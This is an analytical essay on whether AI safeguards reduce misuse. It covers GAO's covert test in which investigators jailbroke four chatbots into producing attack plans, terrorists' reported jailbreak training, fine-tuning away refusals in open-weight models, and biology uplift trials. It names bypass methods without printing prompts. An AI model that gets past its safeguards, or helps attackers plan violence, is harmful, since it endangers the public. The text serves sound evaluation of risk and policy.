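Monitoring offsets some of what a bypass adds, because the operator of a hosted model has records that it can pass to the police, whereas a reader who takes a chemistry book off a shelf leaves no trace. Search engines also keep records, so the difference is smaller with Google than with a library. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper recommends watching for users who ask more than one or two questions about biological hazards and quietly restricting their accounts.

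With monitoring, a bypass could even reduce harm overall. In the example, the bypass multiplies an attacker's chance of success by one and a half. If monitoring stopped a third of the attackers who used the bypass before they could act, the two effects would cancel out. If it stopped more, there would be less harm than if these attackers had used only the library. This works only for hosted models, and only if someone acts on the records. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, the developer of an open-weight model normally can't see what people do with it.

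Discovering the misuse late can still help prevent a physical attack, because the user probably still has to buy supplies, travel and prepare, and the police could intervene during those days or weeks. Suspending the account does little on its own, because the user can keep a copy of the plan.

### The GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tried to find out whether ordinary chatbots would help plan a terrorist attack. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to look into the misuse of commercial AI. GAO released the results in November 2026 in a report titled *Artificial Intelligence*. They are the most difficult evidence for sceptics to dismiss, and they also show how hard it is to establish uplift.

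The investigators picked the four most used American platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, based on survey and web traffic data. They chose two scenarios, an explosive device intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic damage, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*, these were the consumer versions available that spring (Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash), and all refused at first. The investigators then used common techniques to bypass the safeguards and had a plan from each platform in under 12 hours. The plans named targets and methods, and most also proposed a time. GAO did not disclose its prompts or which platform produced each plan.

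GAO checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and called the plans "largely viable". Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had looked at the explosive design and confirmed that it would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). Walsh also said in an interview that experts agreed the plans for the grid would have an effect (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*).

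GAO did not test whether a real attack would succeed. It left some instructions untested and modified other tests for safety reasons, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. The output also had mistakes: one plan relied on an event that wasn't taking place on the proposed date, and others included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. Walsh said that the errors were in the grid plans and that the explosives advice had none. A careful attacker might catch a wrong date with a quick search, but a missed barrier could ruin the attempt.

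The test is strong evidence that people could bypass the safeguards on all four platforms, at least as they stood that spring, but much weaker evidence of uplift. Uplift is the difference between the plan a person makes with the chatbot and the plan the same person would have made without it, and GAO looked only at plans made with the chatbot. A bomb squad commander's confirmation that a design would detonate doesn't establish uplift, because the commander would also confirm a working design from a book.

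According to GAO, the information "wasn't new", but the platforms combined it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. If true, that would be a large speedup. Anthropic objected that the test had not shown any advantage over ordinary internet searches. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring a speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. The estimate of weeks or months may well be right, but it is the investigators' opinion, since they never timed the work without a chatbot under the same conditions.

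MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that GAO's report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT supplied from what the investigators added. GAO pointed to further detail in its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately given information that someone could use in an attack. Both may be right, since a chatbot can supply something usable without supplying most of the plan. Professional investigators are also an odd stand-in for an amateur attacker, because they probably need less help but may be better at getting it.

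Isolating the effect of a bypass would require three groups of people with similar backgrounds working on the same task. The first would have only search engines, the second would also have a chatbot with its safeguards intact, and the third would have search engines and the same chatbot with its safeguards bypassed. Experts would grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The difference between the first and second groups would measure what the chatbot adds without a jailbreak, and the difference between the second and third would measure what the jailbreak adds. GAO in effect ran only the bypassed condition, once per platform, and agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing platforms.

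Tech Against Terrorism's much larger test of 130 models has the same limitation. It measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, "not whether a person could act on it". Three in five models failed, and a single complete answer on a mass-casualty subject could be enough for a model to fail.

Monitoring did not work well in GAO's tests. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't determine whether this was a safety measure or a fault. Both platforms in the grid scenario deleted information after giving it to the investigators, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, so an attacker who had saved a copy would still have had it.

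All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the spring. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, but GAO did not verify this. Repeating old requests is also an easy test for a new safeguard, because a determined user who is refused will change the request.

*A Weak First Lock* concludes that the harm depends on the defences behind the chatbot, and says most of them are unfinished. Kapoor and colleagues' framework leads to a similar view. A plan for an explosive is less dangerous where the ingredients are hard to buy without drawing attention, and Walsh himself observed that a chatbot can't go to the shop for its user. Later defences reduce the number of deaths a bypass adds, but they prevent all of those deaths only if they stop everyone.

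### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Real cases should in principle be better evidence than simulated ones, since the people involved had actual intentions and constraints. But most leave the same uncertainty about what would have happened otherwise, and many did not involve a bypass.

On 1 January 2025 a serving American soldier shot himself in a truck that exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT to ask about explosives while preparing. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. Neither the police nor OpenAI described a jailbreak. As far as anyone has shown, he asked ordinary questions and got ordinary answers, so stronger defences against jailbreaks would have made no difference. He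 had also served in the special forces and could presumably have managed without a chatbot, so although the case is evidence that attackers use chatbots, it is poor evidence that ChatGPT made this attack possible.

Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, is a more serious case. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy interviewed 27 former members in northeast Nigeria in 2025 and 2026. "Trial and error can kill you," one former commander told her. "AI gives you accuracy." *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the former members had used major AI systems since 2023 to get more out of their weapons, develop tactics, study failed attacks and improve their security.

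By his account, the commander's alternative to a chatbot was trying things and seeing who survived. People who argue that the information is freely available usually assume a competent person with a search engine and plenty of time. Compared with trial and error, even advice from a public manual could be a considerable uplift if a chatbot found it, explained it and adapted it to the equipment at hand. A group also loses members and materials through trial and error, and calling information "publicly available" leaves out those losses.

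Some of Boko Haram's requests would be unlikely to trigger a safeguard. Juelich mentions fighters who learned to jump motorcycles over defensive trenches, which a stunt rider could also ask about. Other uses apparently did require a bypass. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the group trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. Their account is second-hand, and their article argues for better ways to report jailbreaks. If the reports are accurate, the group considered the blocked answers worth some effort, since people rarely train for something they can get just as easily elsewhere. The group may, however, have overestimated what it was getting.

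Former members may exaggerate or misremember, and there is no similar group without AI to compare them with. Juelich notes that these uses have not led to a mass-casualty attack on the scale that AI companies and security services warn about. She worries that small improvements accumulate and sometimes open up new abilities. Former members told her that AI had been important in their learning to use drones as weapons. She also reports that the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code instead of a software engineer to write guidance software for a rocket. In that case, the alternative to AI was an expert, whom a small armed group may struggle to recruit.

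Tech Against Terrorism, by contrast, found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it studied, apart from one extremist chatbot. Both findings can be true because private chatbot use leaves little for an outside organisation to find. Juelich learned of it only because former members agreed to talk to her.

Some incidents are too uncertain to count as evidence either way. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests its proposed rules on ten incidents, including a near miss involving a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Nobody has confirmed that AI was involved in that case, and the accused already knew some toxicology. In another incident, AI did not help cause the harm, but someone might have detected the harm through it. Such a case is easy to overlook in a list of "AI-related attacks", and it supports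 monitoring more than refusal.

A stronger classifier might hinder the Boko Haram members who learned to jailbreak. It would not have stopped the Las Vegas attacker, who asked ordinary questions, unless the developer had also decided to block those questions, which would have blocked many miners, novelists and students too. If the information really is public, refusing does little harm to these honest users, since they can look it up elsewhere. But a chatbot is worth using because it can select and explain information, and most of its uplift comes from the same ability, so a developer cannot easily remove the uplift without making the chatbot less useful. Casper makes the same point about virology, where a model that helps with legitimate experiments can probably help with harmful ones.

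### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a cyber, biological or chemical attack has happened and works backwards to the likely causes. The paper, from Harvard's Belfer Center, is not entirely independent of Juelich's work on Boko Haram, because she is one of its authors. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

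Casper told the Harvard Gazette that they define a major event as a terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use the same thresholds. The Las Vegas explosion falls far below these thresholds. Casper expects the first major event to involve either an open-weight model or a hosted model with poor safeguards. He thinks a hosted model is very secure against consistent misuse if its developer uses all the available safeguards. That is more optimistic than the UK AI Security Institute's results suggest. Monitoring may explain part of the difference, because Casper counts it as a safeguard and the institute's testers did not risk a ban.

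Casper thinks there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", and is more confident about cyberattacks than about biological or chemical attacks, where there is less open research and there has been no major incident. If one occurred, people would dispute whether AI had enabled it. Investigators might find a chat log full of relevant questions, as they did in Las Vegas, and still not know whether the attacker would have failed without the answers. Evidence that the attacker had failed before using a chatbot and succeeded afterwards would be more informative.

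The pre-mortem leaves out conventional bombings and shootings, although GAO tested such scenarios and the documented cases mostly involve conventional weapons. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional threats similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire terrorism experts. There is a good case for more attention, since far more people can attempt a conventional attack and some already ask chatbots for help. Similar importance is harder to justify on expected harm. With the invented numbers above, the same uplift would add as many deaths across 20,000 small attempts a year as across two attempts at a mass-casualty attack. This comparison changes if the mass-casualty attempts would almost certainly fail with or without a model, which may be true when amateurs attempt biological attacks.

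## If other models are unguarded, does guarding one matter?

Someone whom Claude or ChatGPT refuses can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, or switch to whichever hosted model has the weakest safeguards. According to the substitution argument, a jailbreak of the best-guarded model therefore adds only what the best unguarded model can't do. Anthropic reasoned this way when it said that weaker models could do everything the reported Fable 5 bypass had exposed.

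The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that safeguards are worthless. Their value depends on how large the difference is and how long it lasts. Roughly:

harm prevented = share of attackers stopped × (monthly harm with the guarded model − monthly harm with the best alternative) × months until the alternative catches up

As an invented example, suppose attackers would cause $100 million of damage a month with unrestricted use of a new model, and $40 million with the best open model. If safeguards block half of the attackers, who then switch to the open model, and open models catch up in six months, the safeguards prevent $180 million of damage. If open models catch up in one month, they prevent $30 million. By the time open models catch up, the developer will probably have released a stronger model, which reopens the gap. On this view, safeguards on closed models (those whose weights the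 developer keeps private) delay the spread of each dangerous ability but don't prevent it permanently.

An attacker would consider more than a model's ability. Nobody can ban the user of a downloaded model or read the logs, so some attackers would prefer one even if it were slightly worse. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest open models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and alter. An amateur may therefore find a hosted model easier to use, at least until somebody shares an altered copy of an open one. Attackers can also combine several models, which may work better than using any single unguarded model.

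### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models by combining many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so by this measure Kimi was at least five months behind. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi, scores 159.4, which is 7.8 points higher than Kimi. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

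For an attacker, the least guarded commercial model may be a closer substitute than any open one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 156.6, well above Kimi K2.6 and less than two points below GPT-5.5, and FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for it at a few hundred dollars each. Anyone who used it would still be exposed to Google's monitoring.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that these models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February. The seven-month figure comes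 from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. On one that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used few networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

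Safeguards on the open models barely affected these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, so AISI asked again. The open models were also cheaper to use. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek, though DeepSeek didn't get as far.

Later results conflict on whether the gap is closing. In August Z.ai reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Z.ai ran that comparison itself, and CyberGym tests how well models find vulnerabilities that are already known. In October *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. That index differs from AISI's measure, so the result doesn't show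 that the lag grew between July and October.

Open models seem closer to the best closed ones at finding flaws than at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep says that GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Code at detecting one common type of flaw. He adds that "nothing open-weight is close" to turning flaws into exploits at scale, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American government institutes later tested Kimi K3 and found that it surpassed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing exploits.

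The evaluation company Vals found a smaller difference in November when it tested models on two simulated corporate networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73% of the objectives, compared with 81% for an OpenAI model available only to approved partners. In the harder scenario, where the model had to move from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21.

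All such estimates depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's May estimate of four months, the gap would be nearer eight. But the post warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that can degrade their performance. For cyber ability, about half a year is a reasonable estimate. AISI cautions that its results don't carry over to other subjects, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

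### OpenAI's worst-case test

Most of these estimates describe open models as their developers released them, but a determined attacker could train one further. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how much this would add. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of a technically skilled attacker with more than a million dollars to spend on computing.

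The researchers first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with dangerous requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it performed about as well as before on general benchmarks. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles from security competitions.

They compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model released about four months earlier. In biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the released model. The study is therefore close to a direct test of the substitution argument. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three, though it roughly matched o3 on a set of outside tests. It scored below o3 in cybersecurity, where the additional training hardly helped.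 Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too early.

A well-funded attacker could therefore have retrained gpt-oss into something roughly as useful as a jailbroken o3. OpenAI already had a more capable model, ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as "High" in biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the retrained gpt-oss below that level.

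OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss added little to what other open models could already do. The team retrained only its own model, so it probably underestimated the others, and the true addition would then be even smaller. But Wallace and colleagues recognise that comparing each release only to the last is a problem, because open models could reach a dangerous level through a series of small steps that each looked unimportant at the time.

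Since then, some open-weight developers have begun to do part of the attacker's work. According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. A two-week evaluation can show what the model does as released, but it may show much less about what a well-funded attacker could modify it to do.

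### What a few months can buy

The web browser Firefox is an example of how defenders can use a delay. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to selected companies instead of the public. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had access and fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla attributes the increase partly to better models and partly to its own improved methods for directing them and filtering out false alarms.

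Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Mythos. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, considers it the first open-weight model to reach Mythos's level. Epoch AI's estimated lag suggests it was somewhat weaker. Either way, Mozilla had at least four months to fix flaws before attackers could download a comparable model, and attackers can't use a bug it fixed in April against a browser that is up to date in August.

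By the end of October, researchers had shown the limits of this protection. Firefox is open source, so Mozilla's fixes can become public before users receive the update that contains them, and a fix reveals where the flaw is. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. If a person using one of these releases visited a malicious website, the attacker could steal files from their computer. Months of early access helped Mozilla find old bugs but did not close the interval between publishing a fix and delivering it. More fixes may also give attackers more to work from. Extra time to fix bugs does little for people who never install updates or who depend on software that nobody maintains.

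Mozilla may have used its access unusually well. A post reproduced by Mediafax describes a paper in which 13 large companies that received Mythos disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison with Chinese technology companies without access. The advantage fell to about 40% when the comparison was with 26 large companies from outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, so they may have been better prepared than most. Finding a flaw also doesn't mean that customers have installed the fix.

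In a few months, companies that make DNA to order could improve how they screen customers and sequences. That is probably too little time to prepare hospitals for a new disease or manufacture a vaccine at scale.

### Futility and a shared minimum

Some people conclude that restricting closed models has little point. After the Vals test, The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* suggested that access limits may work less well than developers had hoped. Lambert had argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but thought the result would look like an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk.

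A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it and doubts "fine" was the right word. The relative calm before October is weaker evidence than he suggests, because defenders had spent months using closed models to fix software before GLM-5.3 arrived. It doesn't show what attackers would have done with Mythos in April.

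Another argument for openness is that defenders need these models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points seem right, because a software company that can update quickly gains more from an open model than an organisation with old equipment and few technical staff.

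The strongest reason to guard closed models even when others are unguarded is that the most dangerous abilities have so far appeared in closed models first. AISI has found this consistently in its cyber tests since 2023. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Even so, the result shows that models can go from always failing to always succeeding in one generation, so a half-year lag before open models catch up is valuable if it covers an improvement that large.

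The substitution argument also depends on what other developers do. If three models can all help with the same attack, guarding one achieves almost nothing when the other two are unguarded, but a great deal when they are already guarded. Each developer could therefore truthfully say that its own safeguards make little difference, even though safeguards on all three models would make a large one. This is the main reason to want a shared minimum standard.

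Such a standard looks achievable for hosted models, because the weakest developers could adopt defences that their competitors already use. It is harder to achieve for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore propose that developers set stricter limits on an open model's capabilities before release than on a closed model's. Z.ai developed the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, so a leading open-weight developer has at least endorsed the principle.

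But it is only a proposal, and governments have not filled the gap. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web. A standard that excluded open models could still stop attackers from switching to a poorly guarded hosted model, but it would protect against misuse of each new ability only until an open model had the same ability.

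## Biological and chemical weapons: what the uplift studies found

Developers guard most heavily against their models helping with biological and chemical weapons, where attempts are rare but a single success could be catastrophic. Several groups have tried to measure the uplift that models give, mostly by letting some people use a model and others only the internet, then comparing their results.

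### Why developers put this harm first

Anthropic focuses on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics, according to the system card (a report of test results) it published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. At that time it ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on the British and American government institutes for them. A US nuclear agency tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, but Anthropic doesn't publish the results. Most of the public evidence is therefore about biology.

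Some steps in making a biological weapon depend on facts that a person could look up, while others depend on tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practising or watching somebody else, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a chatbot could answer every question correctly and a novice could still fail to keep the cells alive. Anthropic wrote that the experts it surveyed generally considered tacit knowledge important, though some thought people overstated it as a barrier.

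Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it treats universal jailbreaks as the main threat. The company acknowledges that its protection is weaker against someone who needs only a little guidance, such as a person who gets a good plan in one sitting and then follows it without the model. It considers this less likely but isn't confident. It also says the possibility that AI could help individuals obtain such weapons is "not yet empirically established".

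### Trials of planning on paper

Two early trials, both from 2024, found no statistically significant effect from using a chatbot. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation had 36 experts, students and novices plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some without. One of the two models slightly lowered the scores and the other slightly raised them. The participants used public chatbots, whose refusals hindered them. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students, using a research version with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than today's.

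Anthropic found a much larger effect with Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 outside contractors had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model), and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic calculated a 2.53-fold uplift from Opus 4.

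Before the trial, Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 fell below the lower threshold, but so close to it that Anthropic felt it could not rule out the danger, and it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution. The upper threshold was a poor choice for this trial because no model could have reached it. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as high.

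It's also unclear how much a score 2.53 times as high would matter in an actual attack. The rubric measures how much of a plan is right, not how likely the plan is to work, and every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. If the same missing step would defeat both a plan that is 25% right and one that is 63% right, the better plan adds no danger until somebody supplies the step. But a person with most of a plan has fewer problems left to solve, and a real attacker would have more than two days. Anthropic called such written trials much weaker than real-world evidence and said it wasn't sure how to convert their results into real-world uplift.

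Few developers had published even this much. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

### Novices answering biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of abilities, all at a computer. The researchers, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English or philosophy and answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. Each usually did one long task, either with models or without.

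Participants answered questions from eight benchmarks relevant to biological weapons and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The model group could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could check one against another. The control group could use the internet without any AI features.

Using models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) in the two groups. The interval around the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the models clearly helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

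On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which gave the novices some advantage. Novices with models also tended to do worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself and novices with models scored 25.3%, so many novices must have either failed to get good answers from the models or made them worse.

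The one benchmark where models didn't help was a long virology design task for which the researchers had given every participant the published paper that explained the central method. The control group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%, which is not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of the models' advantage would have been in finding that paper. This fits the idea that models help people select from public information, but the evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help with the task.

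#### Did the safeguards get in the way?

Participants with access to the models used them with safeguards on, and 89.6% gave no indication of trouble getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations.

That conclusion goes too far. The figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote about their work, and it counts those who didn't mention a difficulty. It doesn't show how many got past a safeguard, and many participants may never have met one. The tasks were dual-use problems of the kind a biology student might bring to a chatbot, and developers deliberately allow many of those. Somebody who openly asked for help with a weapon would probably have had more trouble with safeguards. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, which Anthropic released midway through the study with classifiers against biological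 weapons.

The result does show that a person can get a lot of relevant help without a jailbreak. This is awkward for developers, because safeguards that are working as intended still let much of the uplift through. It also weakens the case for worrying about jailbreaks in particular, since no one needs a jailbreak to get help that the model already gives with its safeguards in place.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that wrong but plausible answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because an attacker who is refused knows to try something else. This might work against a novice who can't spot the error. But a developer that can't reliably tell an attacker from a student would also mislead some students, which could be dangerous in a laboratory.

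### Novices in a laboratory

Answering questions about biology is different from doing laboratory work. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that in early 2025 o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but that it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) raised the same doubt about developers' tests after the release of Opus 4.

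Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial of this so far. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Previous laboratory studies had involved ten people or fewer.

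The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together imitated the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The researchers told them what to achieve, but they had to work out the method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

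The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). In the model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The details are a little more favourable to the models. In the cell task, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, they found that for 21 of the steps, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group had reached that step.

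#### How much the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish the central tasks. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. Because only nine people finished, the trial had little statistical power. The researchers calculated that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The main result therefore doesn't show that models made no difference.

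The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI models make success on a typical task of this sort about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a reduction of about a quarter in the chance of success, but the analysis puts the probability that the AI models helped at about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance.

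There is no sign that this modest advantage compounds into a large one over several tasks. In the same statistical model, the advantage on the three central tasks together was 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If an advantage of 1.4 times had applied independently to three tasks in a row, it would have grown to about 2.7 times. Perhaps it didn't because the people who struggled with one task tended to struggle with the next.

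The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to buy anything in secret, and never had to join the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because they could study only during sessions, couldn't ask anybody for help, and had to stop after eight weeks. A model might also help with things the trial left out, such as setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, especially as models improve.

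### How both results can be right

In one study, models more than tripled novices' accuracy on biology questions, but in another they made little visible difference to how many novices finished the laboratory work. Both studies used models from mid-2025, so the age of the models doesn't explain the difference in results.

Part of the explanation is that the studies measured success differently. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a participant who copied a correct answer from a model got full marks, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. In the laboratory, participants also had to carry out the practical work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, above any single model, probably because a video, unlike written instructions, can show how to handle cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to see them as less helpful, while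 those without access grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

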